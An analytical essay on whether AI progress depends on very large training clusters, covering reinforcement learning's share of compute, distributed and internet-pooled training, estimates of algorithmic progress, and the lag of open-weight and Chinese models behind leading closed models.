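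Models have kept improving since Ord's estimate. OpenAI's flagship models improved faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-5 and Astra than between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ord had allowed for one more jump from a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and Astra may be that jump. Astra also used more total compute than GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from reinforcement learning. The gain is still evidence against any claim that progress from compute was about to stop in late 2025.

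### Why reinforcement learning cannot keep outgrowing the total

Epoch AI expected that reinforcement learning compute could keep growing tenfold every four months for little more than a year. The table shows why, with reinforcement learning starting at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training staying at 100 units.

| Months | Reinforcement learning | Whole run | Growth of the whole run in four months |
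|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 16 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Frontier training runs have historically grown 4.2 times a year, or about 1.6 times every four months. Reinforcement learning can grow much faster than that only while it is a small part of the run. Once it is most of the run, it can grow only as fast as the total, which depends on how quickly the company can add chips. The companies have published too little to show whether growth has slowed as Epoch AI expected.

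Reinforcement learning can substitute for larger clusters only to a limited extent, because developers can make the inexpensive shift into a neglected stage of training only once.

### Whether a large model must come first

The main objection to relying on scattered machines is that reinforcement learning needs a strong pre-trained model to start from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about moves, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

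A model's loss after pre-training predicted its ranking after a large amount of reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.99. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also improved models more if they had pre-trained on more games. Developers can therefore probably raise the returns Ord estimated by pre-training for longer.

Pre-training mattered even more when the models had several tries. Reinforcement learning made the larger models better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but barely changed how often they succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Additional pre-training often improved that rate more. Since taking many attempts is a form of inference scaling, this suggests that pre-training determines much of what inference scaling can achieve.

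Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the score at the first attempt but often reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. There were exceptions, including a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, where that share rose from 34% to 51%. Meta also reports gains both at the first attempt and within 16 attempts, so the pattern may depend on the task and the training method.

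Shen and colleagues used their formulas to calculate how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, so most of the compute still went to pre-training. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pre-training. But the largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of Astra's estimated total, so the 28% is weak evidence for how a leading developer should divide its compute.

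Running a very large model for reinforcement learning also takes many closely linked chips. One copy of a model with 15 trillion parameters needs at least 375 H100s. However, each copy can generate output without a fast link to the others. A site with 30,000 H100s could hold up to 80 copies.

Sending volunteers each new version of a model this large, at 30 terabytes, would be a bigger obstacle. At the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved, each version would take nearly five days to arrive and would be far out of date by then. A one-terabit-per-second connection would deliver it in four minutes, and Microsoft quotes a capacity 400 times higher for its long-distance network. Generation for the largest models can therefore move to other data centres, but not to people's homes without much stronger compression.

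### What still needs a large cluster

Pre-training and the updates in reinforcement learning need closely linked chips, because all the trainer's chips must synchronize at each update. Generating responses for reinforcement learning can use loosely linked chips. If generation takes four fifths of the compute for reinforcement learning, as it did for INTELLECT-2, then the loosely linked share of the final run is four fifths of the share spent on reinforcement learning.

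| Reinforcement learning as a share of the run | Example | Loosely linked | Closely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3% | 97% |
| 28% | Best division in the chess study | 22% | 78% |
| 50% | Grok 4, on Ord's reading | 40% | 60% |
| 91% | Ten times more reinforcement learning than Grok 4 | 73% | 27% |

The four-to-one ratio comes from one run on short mathematics and coding problems. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a larger share as models reason for longer and attempt harder tasks, because more attempts will fail and the model will learn nothing from them.

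The amount of closely linked work can grow even as its share of training falls. If Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning each count as 1 unit of work, and updates are a fifth of the reinforcement learning, then the closely linked work (pre-training plus updates) is 1.2 units. With ten times more reinforcement learning, updates take 2 units and the closely linked work rises to 3, or 2.5 times as much. A developer that expands reinforcement learning while updates remain the same share of it will eventually need a larger trainer.

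A company with dedicated fibre could divide pre-training or the updates among a few large sites, so the close links they need do not require a single campus. Smaller sites with ordinary data centre connections can handle generation, most experiments and serving customers. A developer without a large cluster can also start from a model that someone else pre-trained, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3, but this approach depends on companies with larger clusters continuing to publish their models.

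## How fast progress would be without very large clusters

A developer without a very large cluster might lose a fixed share of its compute, for instance because it has to split its runs, and would then trail the leader by a constant number of months. Or its compute might grow more slowly than the leader's, and the gap would then widen for as long as the slower growth lasted.

### Fixed delays and slower growth

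If a developer has s times less useful compute than it would have with a very large cluster, and compute grows g-fold each year, the delay is:

delay in years = ln s / ln g

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an expert panel, puts g at about 5 for the models that use the most compute. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra imply only about 3, so the table gives both. The last column assumes that each year compute grows fivefold and better methods make each operation three times as productive, so effective compute grows 15-fold.

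| Shortfall in compute | Example | Delay at 5 times a year | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | Sites joined by fast fibre | 11 days | 16 days | 7 days |
| 1.6 times | Eight replicas that rarely synchronise | 3.5 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | A small company against a leading one | 17 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 times | Internet-pooled runs in 2025 | 4.3 years | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |

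A developer with the 1.6-fold penalty gets its models 3.5 months late, both this year and in five years. A developer with a 1,000-fold compute shortage needs more than four years of growth to reach the leader's current compute. It matches the leader's current results after about 2.6 years because it can use the new methods too, but the leader will have advanced by then.

The penalty for splitting grows with the number of replicas. Under the formula of Charles and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given loss grows as the number of replicas to the power 0.236. Suppose a developer can add compute only by adding more sites of the same size, five times as many each year. Its useful compute then grows by a factor of 5^0.764, or about 3.4, each year, and it falls almost three months further behind every year. A developer that keeps eight sites and enlarges each one avoids this slowdown.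 The formula comes from experiments with at most eight replicas, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

### Large companies with many sites

Suppose that no company could build a very large cluster, but the biggest companies could still join smaller sites with their own fibre. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of power at any one site would then be unlikely to slow scaling much. The delay from its 10-gigawatt design is equivalent to at most 11 days of growth in compute, as the table shows. After a campus reached its power limit, a company could keep adding compute by linking another data centre to the network.

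A company that waits an extra year for permits or cable would lose a year of growth, a factor of five, which is far more than the measured penalty for splitting a run among a few sites.

The supply of chips would matter more than their location. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at the end of 2025, and the largest site held less than 2% of them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the capacity of Colossus 2.

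Even this supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Astra's 100,000 chips, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, were at most 1.6% of the world's stock. If runs grew fivefold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of the stock would nearly double every year and pass 10% after about three years. Companies also need chips for customers and experiments, so growth in training runs would eventually have to slow to the stock's growth rate, even if every company had a giant campus.

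### Small operators joined by the internet

Progress would slow much more if training relied only on small operators pooling their chips over ordinary internet connections. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, but was still roughly 1,000 times less than the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that internet-pooled runs would catch up with the largest runs overall in five and a half years if the former kept growing 20-fold a year and the latter fivefold. The gap would then shrink fourfold a year, so the estimate implies a starting gap of about 2,000-fold, while a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years.

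Epoch AI doubts that the operators can find enough chips to keep this up. It compared their networks with two others that pool computers. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, for drug research. Bitcoin pays the owners of specialised machines to process its transactions. The table shows how large each would be as a training network, next to Templar, the largest active training network Epoch AI had found.

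| Network | Size | Compute in a 100-day run (FLOP) | Compared with the largest internet-pooled runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second | 8 × 10^24 | 13 times |
| Folding@home, at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second | 2 × 10^25 | 35 times |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | 3 × 10^27 | 5,000 times |

A network as large as Folding@home could therefore train a model with about as much compute as GPT-4 used. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin could pay for a site of about a gigawatt and train a model larger than Astra. Bitcoin's owners invest because the network pays them, so the comparison holds only if a training network could also pay its participants. Real runs also fall short of a network's rated speed. Templar's training run for Covenant-72B used about a sixteenth of the total in the first row.

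At 20-fold growth a year, internet-pooled runs would reach the scale of Folding@home in about 14 months and that of Bitcoin in just under three years. Epoch AI says the growth could last three to six years, which implies a slower rate. At either rate, these runs would remain smaller than the largest runs. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would be about 160 times larger than internet-pooled runs when those reached the Folding@home scale, and 16 times larger when they reached the Bitcoin scale.

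The published runs have not followed the trend since then. Covenant-72B, finished in 2026, was no larger than the biggest run Epoch AI had counted in December 2025. Astra widened the gap to about 2,000-fold.

Epoch AI does not expect training that pools computers over the internet to catch up with training in large clusters this decade, but it does expect such projects to produce useful open models that trail the leading ones. Better chips and methods help small operators too. Rules that apply only to training at large sites would then cover less of AI development.

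### If no run could grow

In the most severe case, the compute in the largest run stays where it is, however developers arrange their chips. They could still use more compute for experiments and for each answer, but the training run itself would improve only through better methods. If methods make compute a times as productive each year, the remaining rate of progress is:

share of former rate = ln a / (ln a + ln 5)

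This calculation measures progress by the logarithm of effective compute, consistent with the scaling laws. With a = 3, the share is 1.10 / 2.71, or about 41%, so a year's worth of progress would take about two and a half years. The result depends heavily on a, and estimates of a differ.

| Source of the estimate | Growth from better methods, per year | Share of former rate | Time for one former year's progress |
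|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 33% | 36 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 41% | 30 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 53% | 23 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | 59% | 20 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60 times | 72% | 17 months |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) infers its figure from what customers pay to reach a given test score. It uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

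The guess of 10 times a year comes from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which most earlier estimates largely miss. His 80% range is 2 to 50 times. Across that range, progress would continue at 30% to 71% of its former rate.

Ho also shows how fragile the usual method is. Researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line fitted to these two models would imply that efficiency improves fivefold every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

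The highest figure in the table has a similar weakness. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, measures how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A reader on LessWrong replied that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Both used a great deal of compute for what they could do, so later models could match them with much less. The estimate may describe how fast a small developer can catch up with a leader that uses compute inefficiently, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

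Comparing certain models shows roughly how fast AI improves at fixed compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU. Ho calculates an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year from this and similar comparisons. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. On that estimate, training compute grew only about 1.6 times a year between the two, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 10 points a year, compared with about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Progress at nearly constant compute was therefore slower but far from zero. Part of it came from the move to reasoning models, a step developers cannot repeat.

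### Whether better methods need more compute

The calculation for fixed runs assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate, but some of the measured improvement may come from larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla rule.

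The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. It needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Between those points, the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. A developer that increases its compute fivefold therefore nearly doubles the advantage without any new methods, but the gain is counted as algorithmic progress.

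If the same held at the largest scale, new ideas would account for only about 1.5-fold of the measured threefold gain each year. Progress would then continue at about 16% of its former rate if training runs stopped growing, instead of 41%. This is an extreme case, and the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of Astra's estimate. They also didn't test better training text or later training.

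Better data is the main reason to expect a smaller slowdown. Ho thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner text, text written by other models, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on these. Better data may help a model of any size, and it would explain why models improved in 2025 even though training compute grew little. But Ho notes that the gain could also depend on scale, and nobody has measured whether it does.

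Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas also work only at larger scale. For example, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with one as small as GPT-2. If a developer must test an idea in a large run before relying on it, a shortage of large clusters slows research as well as training.

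*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how far researchers can make up for missing compute, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can largely replace the other. If the two matter equally at the start and research labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, research output rises by a factor of 4.3 at σ = 2, a factor of 1.8 at σ = 0.5, and not at all at σ = 0.

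The paper's baseline model finds that the two are strong substitutes. Its alternative model, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the largest runs, estimates σ at about 0, meaning almost no substitution. The same data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need experiments near that size. The data are limited because companies publish little about their research compute or pay.

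AI systems that do research could in principle replace some of the missing compute. If each improvement in AI sped up the next by enough, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Economists call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that it requires AI to rapidly increase the share of research tasks it can do and rapidly reduce the compute it needs to do them.

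For each measure, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of times the measure doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without limit only if both returns exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

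The only compute in this model is the chips that run the AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments and training, which a world short of large clusters would lack. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both as possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the compute to run AI researchers. If any of these limits progress, 49% is too high. Philip Trammell raises another limit in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

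Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks, though not strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. The best evidence for his view is that much smaller developers, such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (a Chinese company also called Z.ai), use most of their research compute for experiments, as the leading developers do. If ideas were easy to find without compute, small companies would have little reason to do this.

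Because most experiments need far fewer chips than a leading training run, researchers with plenty of chips but no very large clusters would lose only the largest tests, and they could run some of those across several sites. In a general chip shortage, they would lose experiments of every size. The fixed-run calculation is therefore too optimistic for a general shortage, and more accurate for a limit on the size of single sites.

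### Developers that already have less compute

Some companies have had to work with much less compute than the leaders for years, and their results are the nearest thing to an experiment on how fast AI would progress without very large clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both are Chinese companies, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning that the parameters are published. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so comparisons of open and closed models overlap heavily with comparisons of Chinese and American ones.

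Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first did as well as a new open-weight model.

| What researchers compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| The same, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
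| Open-weight and closed models, questions about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The September and October 2026 figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the Chinese comparison is also from Epoch AI. Epoch AI found an average of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

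*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluates Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests narrowed. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them.

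These lags are shorter than the calculated delays. A developer with a tenth of the compute should be about 10 months behind if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 7 months behind if methods improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, an eleventh of the speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.

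The companies sound less confident than one would expect from the scores. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Nathan Lambert, who has spoken to most of the Chinese laboratories, calls them "heavily resource limited" in remarks published by PodRocket, and sees no immediate way for them to scale up training as the large American companies do.

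Chinese developers also have less access to very large sites than American developers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. But Chinese developers do have some large clusters. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

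### Why the lag understates the value of compute

Smaller developers benefit from research that others paid for. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with much less compute. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. Knowing that something works saves a developer many failed experiments. Ho points out that large companies copy small ones as well, so shared methods do not fully close the gap between them.

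Training on the output of stronger models helps small developers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. In comparison, 4 billion were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. He guesses that the technique lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

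A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold gap in compute to about 3.3-fold. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that is a lag of about five months, close to what Epoch AI measures. Copying could therefore account for the whole difference between the predicted and observed lags, but the threefold saving is only a guess, so the match does not prove that copying is the cause.

Copying also has limits. When DeepSeek trained small models on R1's output, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%, though it solved 84% of a set of mathematics problems. A developer cannot use this technique to overtake the model it copies, and if nobody trained stronger models, developers who rely on copying would slow down too. The lag of four to seven months is therefore weak evidence of how much slower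 the whole field would be.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because some testers access open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

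CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects notes that CAISI's estimate of the gap depends heavily on its choice of tests, one of which is private. It adds that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models with simple tools, although developers now train them to work inside much more elaborate software.

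A model can also be only a few months behind the leaders and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, only 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. When the leaders have just made a large jump, it does not yet show how long the follower will take to match it.

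The gap in compute will probably widen over the next few years, which will make the comparison more informative. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and projects that Horinger will grow less than twofold by early 2028. If the lag stays at four to seven months as the gap widens, then either having a smaller cluster is less of a disadvantage than the scaling laws suggest, or copying has become more effective. If the lag grows with the gap, that would support the view that leading developers need the largest clusters.
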